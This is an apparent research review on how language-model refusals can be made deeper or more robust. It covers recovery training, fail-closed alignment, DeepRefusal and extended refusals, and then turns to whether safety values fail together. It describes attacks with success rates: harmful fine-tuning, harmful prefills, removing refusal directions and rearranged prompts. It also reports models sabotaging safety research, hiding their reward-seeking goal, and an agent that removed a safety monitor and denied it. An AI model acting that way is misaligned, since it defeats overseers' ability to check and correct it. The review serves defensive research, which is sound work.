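Qi and colleagues suggest that nothing in ordinary training data pushes a model to learn safe behaviour beyond the first few words of a response. People who write example answers do not begin to help with a crime and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning scores answers that the model wrote itself, and once those answers all begin with a refusal, there are few bad starts left to penalise.

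*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical reason. Training adjusts the weights most where the model's prediction is uncertain or wrong. After "I cannot help with", a base model can already predict the rest of a refusal fairly well, so the later tokens produce only small adjustments. If the model gives the expected token a probability above 1 − ε, the sensitivity of its prediction to changes in the weights is less than C × √(2ε), where C is a constant. For ε = 0.0002, the limit is 0.02 × C.

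The theorem assumes near-certainty, but Lyu and colleagues measured probabilities closer to 0.5. At that level the limit is too loose to rule anything out, so the argument explains why training tends to be shallow but does not prove that it must be. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers another explanation, in which early tokens receive a stronger training signal because fewer steps of computation precede them.

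### What fine-tuning does to the first tokens

Fine-tuning changes the model's predictions most at the same few tokens. Harmful answers open with words to which a safety-trained model assigns very low probability, and training on unlikely words produces large adjustments. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model on 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate rose from 1.5 percent to 22.4 percent after two training steps, 76.4 percent after four and 87.9 percent after six.

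Training on harmless data also changed the start of the answer most. The Llama model had learned to open its replies to ordinary requests with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but responses in task-specific datasets usually begin with the answer itself. Correcting this habit takes large changes to the opening tokens, and Qi and colleagues think these changes accidentally disrupt refusals. After ten steps of training on dialogue summaries, the attack success rate had reached 22.1 percent, and several hundred more steps raised it only slightly.

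### Training a model to recover

To deepen the protection, Qi and colleagues trained the Llama model on what they called safety recovery examples. Each combines a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. The researchers cut off the harmful answer after k tokens and put the refusal directly after it, even in mid-sentence. The model then learns to produce the refusal from that starting point. In half of the cases k was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and in the other half it was a random number from 1 to 100. Training minimises

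0.2 × [−log P(r | x, first k tokens of h)] + 0.8 × [−log P(y | z)]

where z is a harmless request and y is the model's original answer to it. The second term keeps the model's other behaviour from drifting.

Training on only 256 sets of request, answer and refusal cut the attack success rate from 42.1 to 2.8 percent after five harmful tokens, and from 57.0 to 4.5 percent after 40. The divergence from the base model also rose at later positions. The training helped against disturbances it had not included, though less evenly. The rate fell from 54.9 to 11.3 percent under unusual sampling settings, but only from 36.5 to 18.4 percent for prompts optimised to defeat refusal. General helpfulness dropped slightly.

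### Protecting the opening during fine-tuning

Qi and colleagues also designed a fine-tuning loss that limits how far the opening tokens can move. Let r now stand for a ratio, the probability that the model currently gives to a token of the training text divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The loss for that token is

(2 / β) × log(1 + r^(−β))

and its effect is to multiply the ordinary training adjustment by

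w = 2 / (1 + r^β)

At the start r is 1, so w is 1 and training proceeds as usual. As the token becomes more probable, w shrinks, and β controls how quickly. With β = 2, w falls to 0.4 when the token's probability has doubled and to 0.02 when it has risen tenfold. With β = 0.1, w falls only to 0.97 and 0.89. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, so that the model could still learn its new task from the later tokens.

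They combined this loss with a warm-up that keeps adjustments small during the first ten steps. The table gives the Llama model's attack success rate, in percent, after fine-tuning on four kinds of data. The last column is for the recovery-trained model after ordinary fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary | Ordinary with warm-up | Protected opening | Protected opening with warm-up | Recovery-trained model |
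|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9 | 89.4 | 29.1 | 4.6 | 55.2 |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 3.8 | 23.1 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| School mathematics | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 0.9 |

The new loss clearly helped on harmful data, where a warm-up alone did nothing. On harmless data, the warm-up alone gave most of the benefit, and for dialogue summaries the new loss did almost nothing without it. Protecting only the opening of the response was important for keeping the model useful. When the researchers set β to 2 at every position, the attack success rate after harmful fine-tuning was 0.5 percent, but a model fine-tuned on mathematics in the same way solved only 2.1 percent of the problems, against 41.7 percent with ordinary fine-tuning.

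This loss works only if whoever fine-tunes the model uses it, so it suits a company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers. It cannot protect a model whose weights are public, but recovery training can, because its effects are already in the weights before release.

### How far recovery extends

Recovery training also has limits. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested a Gemma 2 model on answers that already contained 500 harmful tokens. The ordinary version refused to continue in at most 1.3 percent of cases on each of four test sets. A recovery-trained version refused far more often, in 47 to 61 percent of cases, but was still unreliable.

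Harmless fine-tuning also removed this ability quickly. When responses began with 100 harmful tokens, the recovery-trained model's refusals fell from 90 to 10 percent after 50 steps of training on general instructions. This is consistent with the last column of the table, where Qi and colleagues tested ordinary harmful requests without a harmful opening. After harmless fine-tuning, a model may therefore still refuse at the start of a response but lose its ability to recover later, and standard safety tests would miss the loss.

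The position of the disturbance matters too. In tests by Lyu and colleagues, a recovery-trained Llama model gave harmful answers 3.8 percent of the time after a short disturbance at the start, but 18.4 percent of the time when the disturbance came partway through a refusal. Training on disturbances at varied positions reduced the mid-refusal rate to 2.7 percent but raised the rate for disturbances at the start to 6.5 percent. Lyu and colleagues conclude that depth alone is not enough and that a model should learn to recover from any point in its answer.

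In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) obtained deeper protection without recovery examples. They took three models whose built-in safety had been removed and trained them on pairs of safe and unsafe answers, ordered from easy to hard. A pair counted as easy if the model's own answer was already closer to the safe one. Training had three stages, each of which introduced harder pairs gradually and used the model from the previous stage as its new reference point. The comparison models were trained on the same pairs in random order.

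To measure depth, they calculated how much training suppressed each token of an unsafe answer:

δ(t) = log P_before(yₜ) − log P_after(yₜ)

Here yₜ is the token at position t, and the two probabilities come from the model before and after safety training. Unlike the divergence that Qi and colleagues used, δ concerns only the token in the unsafe answer. Over 200 unsafe answers per model, the mean δ at positions 20 to 100 was 3.3 with random ordering and 9.0 with the curriculum. If these are natural logarithms, training made a typical unsafe token about 27 times less probable with random ordering and about 8,100 times less probable with the curriculum.

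The curriculum made the protection stronger, but not necessarily more evenly spread. Suppression roughly tripled over the whole answer and rose 2.7-fold at positions 20 to 100, so the later tokens gained no more than the others. The attack success rate after a bad start still fell substantially, from 60.0 to 23.5 percent in Qwen, from 41.6 to 29.1 percent in Llama and from 34.2 to 15.3 percent in Yi. The remaining failures show that a model can assign a very low probability to one harmful wording and still produce another.

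*ShallowDefend* (2026) instead keeps the decision concentrated in one place. The model first writes an assessment of the request, then a decision that controls the rest of its answer. Training changes the model's predictions throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision, and the changes fade afterwards. As a result, the decision depends less on a stock refusal phrase, but the answer still depends on that one decision.

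### Recognising harm late in an answer

A model that fails to stop a harmful answer may still represent it internally as harmful. Chat formats open each assistant turn with a fixed marker, and in safety training refusals usually come right after it. Zhang and colleagues inserted this marker again partway through harmful and harmless answers and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity there. Across several model families, the classifier distinguished the two kinds of answer with more than 99.5 percent accuracy. Classifiers that used the activity at the answer's last token did consistently worse.

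Zhang and colleagues turned this finding into two safeguards, neither of which changes the model's weights. The first inserts the marker at intervals, lets the model write up to 20 tokens on a separate branch, and stops the answer if that branch contains a refusal. When the answer already contained 500 harmful tokens, this raised the Gemma model's refusal rate from almost zero to between 79 and 94 percent. The second safeguard stops the answer whenever the classifier detects harm. It caught nearly all harmful answers at depths of up to 2,500 tokens, with few false alarms. After 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning, it still caught more than 99 percent at a depth of 100 tokens.

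These results fit Reblitz-Richardson's finding that a model's moral knowledge is largely separate from its refusal direction. Fine-tuning can apparently break the link between recognising harm and refusing without removing the recognition. But the classifier shows only that the information is available at the marker, and added software stops the response. Some harmful text can appear before a check, and anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave the checks out.

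### Whether later chances work like spare copies

Later chances to refuse, like spare copies of a gene, provide backup only if they can fail independently. If one cause can disable them all, adding more helps little.

The text itself is one shared cause, because every later prediction depends on what the model has already written, and models tend to continue consistently with it. This makes an answer more like Waddington's ball on the hillside than a set of gene copies. The opening sends the answer into a valley of either refusing or complying, and each further token takes it deeper. Recovery training resembles canalization because it teaches the model to return to refusal after a disturbance, and like canalization it can fail when the disturbance is large.

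Refusals at different points in a response can also fail together if they depend on the same internal signal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues disabled refusal by removing one direction at every token position. If a refusal at the 200th token depends on the same direction as a refusal at the first, losing that direction removes both. However, models differ in how much they depend on one direction. Reblitz-Richardson found no direction in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, whose removal eliminated refusal while leaving the model coherent.

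Longer refusals may reduce this dependence. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, trained three models to describe the topic neutrally, then refuse, then explain why. With the main refusal direction removed, these models still refused more than 90 percent of harmful requests, while the originals refused 14 to 21 percent. But the originals had received no extra training, so the comparison does not separate the effect of longer refusals from that of additional safety training.

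*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on recovery training. Coalson and Hong removed the main refusal direction from four recovery-trained models. Three of them then complied with only 3 to 9 percent of harmful requests, compared with 65 to 93 percent for their original versions, so recovery training had evidently given them some way to refuse without that direction. The fourth, a larger Gemma model, complied with 32.5 percent. Conversely, independent refusal mechanisms do not guarantee safe behaviour throughout a response. Coalson and Hong's own method, which trains in several such mechanisms, outperformed recovery training against manipulated prompts but left a Llama 3 model complying with more than 80 percent of requests after a bad start.

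## Training several independent refusal mechanisms into a model

Ordinary safety training never requires a model to refuse without its usual mechanism, so it doesn't push the model to learn a backup. Coalson and Hong's method, fail-closed alignment, blocks that mechanism during training and teaches the model to refuse without it.

In engineering, a system fails closed if it denies access when part of it breaks, like an electric lock that stays shut in a power cut, and fails open if it grants access instead. Coalson and Hong argue that most language models fail open. They tested six types of manipulated prompt that varied widely in wording and design, and all six weakened activity along the model's refusal direction, by up to 83 percent.

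### How fail-closed training works

Training proceeds in rounds. The researchers first search for a direction in the model's internal activity that controls whether it refuses. They then train the model to refuse harmful requests while that direction is blocked at every layer and token. In the second round, they search the retrained model for the direction it now relies on, and train it again with both directions blocked. By the tenth round, the model has to refuse with ten directions blocked. The finished model runs without any blocks.

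In round k, training minimises

−log P(y | x, directions 1 to k blocked) + λ × D(original, current)

averaged over the training examples. In the first term, x is a harmful request and y is a refusal, so the term is small when the model gives the refusal a high probability despite the blocks. The second term concerns harmless requests, for which nothing is blocked. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's predictions and the current model's, summed over the tokens of an answer, and λ sets how much it counts.

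Without the second term, a model could satisfy the first by refusing everything. When Coalson and Hong set λ to 0 for a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion weights, it complied with only 40.8 percent of harmless requests. Raising λ to 2 increased compliance to 94.5 percent but also increased the attack success rate from 0.1 to 1.8 percent. They chose λ = 1.

The training data consists of 5,000 harmful requests and 4,700 harmless ones, 200 of which only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. With few exceptions, the original model wrote the answers. Training on answers from other sources nearly doubled the attack success rate in the small Gemma model, perhaps because the model spent part of its training learning an unfamiliar style.

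### Results against manipulated prompts

Coalson and Hong tested the method on five models with 2 to 14 billion weights, from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. They used the six types of manipulated prompt with 200 harmful requests, except for one combination of model and attack, where they used 100. For three of the types, software tailored the prompts to each defended model, which is a harder test than a fixed list.

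They compared the method with recovery training and three other defences. Latent adversarial training disturbs the model's internal activity in ways that provoke harmful answers, then trains the model to resist. Continuous adversarial training does the same to the numbers that represent the input. DeepRefusal, introduced in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), is the most similar to their method. It blocks one refusal direction at random places during training.

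The table gives averages over the five models, in percent.

| Training | Attack success rate | Compliance with ordinary harmless requests | Compliance with harmless requests that sound dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 28.4 | 98.4 | 92.4 |
| Fail-closed alignment | 1.6 | 97.5 | 79.6 |
| Latent adversarial training | 2.1 | 94.0 | 61.2 |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3 | 94.2 | 59.6 |
| Continuous adversarial training | 4.5 | 94.7 | 46.4 |
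| Recovery training | 11.1 | 96.8 | 58.8 |

The fail-closed models' lead over latent adversarial training was only 0.44 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.051), and latent adversarial training did better on the two largest models. The fail-closed models had a clearer advantage in compliance with harmless requests, at 88.5 percent compared with 70.5 to 77.8 percent for the other methods, when the two kinds of harmless request are weighted equally. They still refused about one in five harmless requests that sounded dangerous, although that figure is based on only 50 prompts per model.

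The averages obscure a serious weakness to prompts that rearranged the words of a request. The fail-closed version of the 9-billion-weight Gemma model complied with 21.5 percent of these prompts, and the recovery-trained version complied with 82 percent, the same as the original model. Latent adversarial training and DeepRefusal held the rate at zero. In the recovery-trained version, the prompts had reduced activity along the refusal direction by 96.4 percent. Restoring the direction during the response brought compliance down to zero, but adding a random signal of the same strength left it at 80 percent, so the model evidently still depended on a single direction.

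Repeated attempts also get past some refusals. When software tried up to 7,200 random variations of each request, the fail-closed versions of Llama 2 and the smaller Gemma model eventually complied with 14 and 12 percent of the requests, compared with 98 and 82 percent for the original models.

### Removing ten learned signals

Any additional safety training might lower the attack success rate, so a low rate does not prove that a model has independent mechanisms. To test what blocking the earlier directions contributed, Coalson and Hong trained two versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. One followed the full method, while the other blocked only the newest direction in each round and left the earlier ones available. They then removed the ten directions found during training, one after another, until none remained.

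| | All earlier directions blocked in training | Only the newest direction blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Directions that, when strengthened, made the model refuse over 20 percent of harmless requests | 5 | 5 |
| Directions that made it refuse over 90 percent | 3 | 1 |
| Attack success rate with no directions removed | 0 percent | 0 percent |
| Attack success rate with all ten removed | 1 percent | 97 percent |

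Both versions had several directions that could trigger refusal, but only the first kept refusing without them.

The likely reason is that the variant let the model reuse old mechanisms. Suppose a model first refuses using direction A, and blocking A teaches it to use B. If the next round blocks only B, the model can go back to A, whereas blocking both forces it to find a third mechanism. The variant's failures rose steadily as the researchers removed more directions, which suggests that the directions jointly produced refusals. On manipulated prompts, attacks on the smaller Gemma model succeeded one-fifth as often with the full method as with the variant.

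The 1 percent figure needs careful interpretation because the test repeats a condition from training, when the model had to refuse with these directions blocked. When Coalson and Hong searched the finished Llama 3 model again and removed one newly found direction, it complied with 17 percent of harmful requests, compared with 93 percent for the original model and 1 percent after the removal of all ten old directions. Across four models and two search methods, the average was 2.5 percent, compared with 5.5 to 22.4 percent for the other defences.

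A more persistent search might find more refusal mechanisms to remove. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) did not test fail-closed alignment, but it searched models with other trained defences again after each removal. Even the best-defended of these models eventually complied with 58 percent of harmful requests.

Harmful requests clearly activated the first five directions, but activity along the other five was close to zero, so the model does not have ten equal backups. Coalson and Hong suspect that the later rounds taught the model to refuse in a way that a single direction cannot capture. In the smaller Gemma model, the attack success rate stopped falling after the seventh round.

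Even the five active directions can all be weakened by the same prompt. One type of manipulated prompt reduced activity along all of them by 10 to 15 percent. Two other types cut activity along the first two by more than half and along the remaining three by 25 to 45 percent. The model usually still refused because enough activity remained, so its robustness came more from spare activity than from having mechanisms that fail independently.

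### Blocking one signal at random

DeepRefusal uses a single direction, which Xie and colleagues calculate before training and never change. For each layer they make a random choice, Q, and for each token within the layer another, M. Each is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The activity h at that layer and token then becomes

h − Q × M × (the part of h along the refusal direction)

so the direction disappears only where both choices are 1. Xie and colleagues chose p = 0.5, which blocks the direction in about a quarter of places. The model has to rebuild its refusal from whatever is left, and the places change constantly, so it cannot rely on any particular layer or token. The training also includes recovery examples that begin with 20 to 25 harmful tokens.

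The researchers varied p in Llama 3 and tested what happened when they removed the model's refusal direction everywhere. Over-refusal here is the share of 200 harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model declined.

| p | Attack success rate without the refusal direction | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7 percent | 20.0 percent |
| 0.1 | 79.7 percent | 22.0 percent |
| 0.3 | 73.5 percent | 23.5 percent |
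| 0.5 | 3.3 percent | 28.5 percent |
| 0.7 | 0 percent | 40.5 percent |
| 1 | 0 percent | 49.5 percent |

Light blocking gave almost no protection against losing the direction altogether, but protection rose sharply between 0.3 and 0.5. Above 0.5, heavier blocking mostly made the model refuse more harmless requests. These figures come from one model, so the threshold may differ in others.

At p = 0.5, DeepRefusal worked well against most of the disturbances that Xie and colleagues tried on four models. But Llama 2 still complied with 36.9 percent of harmful requests after removal of a direction calculated from the trained model, and Mistral complied with 73.5 percent of requests disguised as computer code, down from 86.5 percent before training. Coalson and Hong also found DeepRefusal less robust than Xie and colleagues did. For Llama 3, Xie and colleagues report an attack success rate of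 0.2 percent after removal of the refusal direction in their main test, whereas Coalson and Hong measured 16 percent with one way of finding the direction and 37.5 percent with another.

Xie and colleagues also trained a version without recovery examples. It kept refusing after losing its refusal direction, but when an answer had already begun to comply with a harmful request, it went on to give harmful content in 83.7 percent of cases, compared with 0.4 percent for the version trained with recovery examples. Fail-closed training uses no such examples, which may be why the Llama 3 model it produced was so vulnerable when an answer had already begun to comply. At least in this model, protection against losing an internal signal and protection late in a response apparently need separate training.

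*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) describes an earlier method that recalculates the refusal direction every four training steps and trains the model to refuse without it. When Xie and colleagues tried a similar version of their own method, the resulting model complied with 75.8 percent of harmful requests after the refusal direction was removed. They found that the recalculated directions were unstable. The model may also have complied because each new direction replaced the last, as in Coalson and Hong's weaker variant, so it could return to relying on old mechanisms.

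### Longer and more varied refusals

Extended-refusal training changes only the form of a model's refusals. Abu Shairah and colleagues hypothesized that short, formulaic refusals leave a concentrated signal that is easy to remove, so they had GPT-4o write longer ones, with topic summaries and explanations, for 4,289 harmful requests. They combined these with 5,711 ordinary examples and trained three models, with 1.5 billion to 7 billion weights, on the mix.

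These models still refused after losing their main refusal direction, and their internal activity still separated harmful requests from harmless ones. In the smallest model, removing the direction shrank the distance between the two groups by 13 percent, compared with 38 percent in the original model.

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, offers a possible explanation. If training examples nearly all begin with "I'm sorry", they push the model's activity in nearly the same direction. Varied openings push it in several. Labunets measures the variety with a quantity called stable rank, which for the first tokens of the refusals is

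stable rank = 1 / f

where f is the share of refusals that start with the most common token. If all refusals start with the same token, the stable rank is 1. If four openings are equally common, it is 4. In a model with 1 billion weights, training on more varied openings tended to spread the refusal signal over more directions and to make removing any one of them less effective. Extended refusals open with the topic of the request, so their first words naturally vary. But nobody has separated the effect of varied openings from that of the longer explanation, and the evidence on openings comes from one very small model.

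Using a variety of safety measures in pretraining may also help. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) found that a small model kept refusing after losing a refusal signal if its pretraining had combined filtered data, rewritten harmful text, safety labels and example refusals. Versions with fewer of these ingredients were generally less robust.

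### Costs in helpfulness and ability

Over-refusal is the most visible drawback of these methods, but they can also make a model less capable or less pleasant to talk to. Fail-closed training slightly lowered average accuracy on six tests of general ability, from 63.4 to 62.9 percent, and a conversation quality score, from 6.6 to 6.3 out of 10.

DeepRefusal barely changed Llama 3's general knowledge, but it lowered the model's score on school mathematics from 75.4 to 72.4 percent and its conversation score from 6.9 to 5.9. Ordinary refusal training on the same data lowered the conversation score to 6.3, so blocking the refusal direction probably accounts for only part of the drop. Coalson and Hong compared DeepRefusal with their own fail-closed method on Granite 4.1, a more recent model from IBM. Attacks succeeded 0.7 percent of the time with DeepRefusal and 1.9 percent with the fail-closed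 method. But the DeepRefusal model complied with only 64.9 percent of harmless requests, compared with 99.8 percent for the fail-closed model.

A low attack success rate can even be a symptom of damage, because a model that writes gibberish or refuses everything also gives no harmful answers. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, therefore scored defences with

(1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, knowledge retained)

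where every quantity runs from 0 to 1, except that knowledge retained can exceed 1. Because the middle factor takes the worst of three measures, a model cannot make up for incoherent answers by refusing fewer innocent requests. A Llama model with 1 billion weights had a harm score of only 0.003 after latent adversarial training, but it refused 86 percent of harmless requests. Its overall score was 0.087, against 0.376 for the undefended model.

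Brugere and colleagues tested seven defences on eight models, but did not test fail-closed alignment, DeepRefusal or extended refusals. The 2024 method that recalculates the refusal direction scored below the undefended model on five of the eight. The team used each method's published settings, which may have suited some models poorly. Even so, a defence that works on the models in its original paper may do more harm than good on others.

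Extended-refusal training lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points, and the trained models give longer answers than many users would want. Removing the refusal direction afterwards lowered the extended-refusal Llama 2 model's knowledge score from 46.4 to 41.8 percent and made about one answer in ten incoherent. The original Llama 2 lost less than a point after the same removal and stayed fully coherent. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal had become more entangled with the model's other functions.

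Coalson and Hong saw something similar when they disabled the individual neurons most involved in safety. Three of the four original models reached an attack success rate of at least 85 percent with less than an 8 percent loss of general accuracy. The fail-closed models either never reached that rate or lost about 19 percent of their accuracy before they did. A mechanism that shares parts with useful abilities is hard to remove without damaging those abilities. Similarly, natural selection preserves a yeast protein's backup function when the protein also has a separate function of its own.

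### Larger models and later fine-tuning

None of these studies trained a model with more than 14 billion weights. Coalson and Hong also left out models trained to reason at length before answering. They caution that such models may refuse by different mechanisms and that their method might not work on those mechanisms.

A more important gap for anyone releasing a model's weights is the testing of refusal after later fine-tuning. Coalson and Hong's main results do not cover it, and Xie and colleagues and Brugere and colleagues explicitly exclude it. Removing a direction is a poor substitute for this test because it takes away one signal and leaves the weights that produce the others intact, whereas fine-tuning changes many weights at once and could weaken every refusal mechanism together.

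The theory of duplicate genes gives another reason for doubt. Selection preserves a backup only if the original fails often enough for the backup to matter. Fail-closed training meets that condition artificially, by making the original mechanisms fail on every harmful training example. If a company then trains the model on mathematics problems, the training no longer makes those mechanisms fail or rewards the model for keeping the backups. By analogy, the backups might fade unnoticed, since the model could still pass ordinary safety tests using its main mechanism. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning a fail-closed model on harmless data and then removing its refusal directions again.

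All these methods train a model to decline harmful requests, which is only one part of behaving well. For example, the test scenario about designing a successor contains no harmful request, so extra refusal mechanisms might not affect the model's choice.

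## Whether a model's values fail together

A model that is designing its successor could have more than one reason to make the successor loyal to its developers' goals. Training might have given the model both a commitment to human oversight of AI and a commitment to honesty that rules out secretly building in its own goals. If either commitment is enough on its own, the model will behave well even when the other is missing. As with spare copies of a gene, this protection depends on whether the two fail independently.

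### The arithmetic of correlated failures

Suppose that two safeguards each fail with probability p, and let r be the correlation between their failures. It is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if they always happen together. Then

P(both fail) = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

The first term is the chance that both would fail if they were independent, and the second is what the correlation adds.

| Chance that each safeguard fails | Both fail, r = 0 | Both fail, r = 0.1 | Both fail, r = 0.5 | Both fail, r = 1 |
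|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1 percent | 1.9 percent | 5.5 percent | 10 percent |
| 1 percent | 0.01 percent | 0.11 percent | 0.51 percent | 1 percent |

Once one safeguard has failed, the other fails with probability p + r × (1 − p), which is 55 percent for p = 0.1 and r = 0.5. Reducing each safeguard's failure probability tenfold, to 0.01, cuts joint failures a hundredfold if the safeguards are independent, but only about elevenfold if r is 0.5, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the correlation.

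### Anthropic's two commitments

Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) to describe the values it wants its Claude models to have, and uses the document in training them. The document sets out two commitments, each of which can limit the damage if the other fails. A model is "broadly safe" if it does not undermine appropriate human oversight, including efforts to correct, retrain or stop it. It is "broadly ethical" if it has good personal values, is honest and avoids harmful actions. The argument covers the four possible combinations of having or lacking each property.

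| | Good values | Bad values |
|---|---|---|
| Broadly safe | Safety costs very little | People can prevent disasters |
| Not broadly safe | Catastrophe may not happen, but only by luck | Catastrophe is possible |

If a model's values turn out to be bad, safety "allows us to avert any disasters that would otherwise occur". Good values protect us less when safety is missing, and if we avoided catastrophe with a model that had good values but wasn't safe, "we were lucky to do so". This is why Anthropic currently wants Claude to put safety first when the two conflict.

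Good values are also meant to compensate for failures among the overseers. An AI that always submitted to control would be only as good as the people controlling it, and Askell and colleagues include Anthropic among those people. They therefore want Claude to avoid clearly unethical actions because of its own values, and not merely because Anthropic approves. They also don't want its safety to depend on whether it accepts their argument for safety. Both are attempts to lower r in the formula.

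Other parts of the document could raise the chance that a model's values fail together. Askell and colleagues argue that a good person in Claude's position would support human oversight, and they expect values that a model understands and endorses to be sturdier than values imposed on it. They may well be right, but if training grounds safety in good character, whatever damages the character may damage safety too. They also observe that training a model in even a narrow behaviour often changes its broader understanding of itself. For example, a model trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this does not serve the user, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the user.

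### OpenAI's single foundation

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The five do not have equal standing, since OpenAI calls faithfulness "the foundation of this approach" in a statement quoted in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI describes faithfulness as understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

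OpenAI had explained its reasons before the update, in *Our approach to the Model Spec*. It wrote that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, and that it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. If it trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it argued, the company would be judging moral questions for everyone.

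Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts the five values, which he sees as rules of action, with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. He thinks the gap between the two companies has widened. In the update, OpenAI removed sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious, which it classed as style guidance. But the new Spec requires the model to support correction and shutdown and to report signs of its own misalignment, so both companies want models that people can correct. They differ more over what should remain if a model's commitment to accepting correction fails. Anthropic hopes good character would remain, whereas OpenAI relies more on firm boundaries and is wary of a model that substitutes its own judgement for people's.

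A foundation could be a common point of failure if the other four values really rest on it. For instance, a model might minimise harm only because the people it serves want that, and would then lose both values at once if it stopped being faithful to them. However, the order of values in a document is weak evidence of how a trained model is structured, and OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that a week earlier the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Oversight and honesty failed together in that incident, but we can't tell from a single case how often they do.

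### Narrow training with broad effects

Emergent misalignment is a better test. It occurs when fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in many unrelated areas. Betley and colleagues first demonstrated it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. When they asked the model questions unrelated to code, some of its answers expressed a willingness to kill people or a wish to take over the world, neither of which had appeared in its fine-tuning data. A comparison model trained on secure code gave no such answers.

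The rate of misaligned answers depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* points out that the well-known figure of 20 percent comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On the 48 questions they had registered in advance, the rate was 6 percent. The damage was broad, but most answers were still acceptable.

Owain Evans, who worked on the original experiment, said on the 80,000 Hours Podcast in 2026 that Anthropic had seen a similar effect in a more realistic setting. The company trained a model on coding tasks, and the model learned to cheat on them. When researchers then used it for safety research in a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work. In other tests, it wrote in its reasoning that its real goal was to earn as much reward as possible, then told the user that its goal was to be helpful and harmless.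 This is a problem for the insurance argument, because learning to cheat damaged both the model's honesty and its support for safety.

### Evidence for a shared persona

Evans thinks that fine-tuning a chat model to write insecure code usually changes it in other ways too, though in principle it need not. His explanation is that the model plays a character, the assistant, and fine-tuning alters that character. Pretraining text describes many generally malicious people but hardly anyone who sabotages code and is otherwise kind and honest, so a generally bad character is the more probable explanation for the bad code.

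In one experiment, Evans's team fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless biographical details, such as a favourite composer, that together matched Adolf Hitler. The model began to give Hitler's name as its own and to express his political views, although the researchers had kept politics out of the data. It had apparently inferred a whole character from these details. When OpenAI reproduced the insecure-code result, a model's written reasoning sometimes mentioned adopting a "bad boy persona".

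A model's written reasoning can be unreliable, so its internal activity provides stronger evidence. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found several features associated with misaligned characters. Strengthening the most influential one, which they called a toxic persona feature, made an ordinary model misaligned, while suppressing it made a misaligned model behave better. A single feature could therefore change behavior in areas with little else in common, just as one refusal direction can control refusals on many topics. Evans's team has found similar controls for traits such as maliciousness and sycophancy, though he cautions that controlling a trait does not explain a model's full conception of it.

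The persona account is probably a simplification, since Weckauff and colleagues found that a model's conduct can differ from how it describes itself. Other researchers have found that different kinds of harmful fine-tuning change overlapping parts of the weights. But their models had 7 to 8 billion weights, and *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found no consistent emergent misalignment from insecure code in models of that size.

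### How often it happens, and when it starts

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* is the largest attempt to reproduce the effect. It fine-tuned each open model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, each twice with different random seeds. The models then completed 240 neutral sentence openings on themes such as deception, power and violence, and another language model scored the completions. A run counted as emergent misalignment only if insecure code made the model significantly worse than secure code did.

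The effect appeared again in GPT-4o. Of the 12 open models, two (DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B) showed it in both runs, three in one run, and seven in neither. The two that showed it in both runs each had more than 200 billion weights, and the effect generally grew with size (r = 0.67). Experiments on small models may therefore overstate how independent values are in the systems that people use most.

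The models usually learned to write insecure code before their other behaviour changed, so the researchers looked for a point to stop training. In five of the seven runs that produced emergent misalignment, an earlier saved version had at least 90 percent of the coding skill and no significant misalignment. In the other two, the best such version had 75 or 87 percent of the skill. Outsiders cannot get intermediate versions of GPT-4o, but training it with much smaller adjustments removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 98 percent of the skill.

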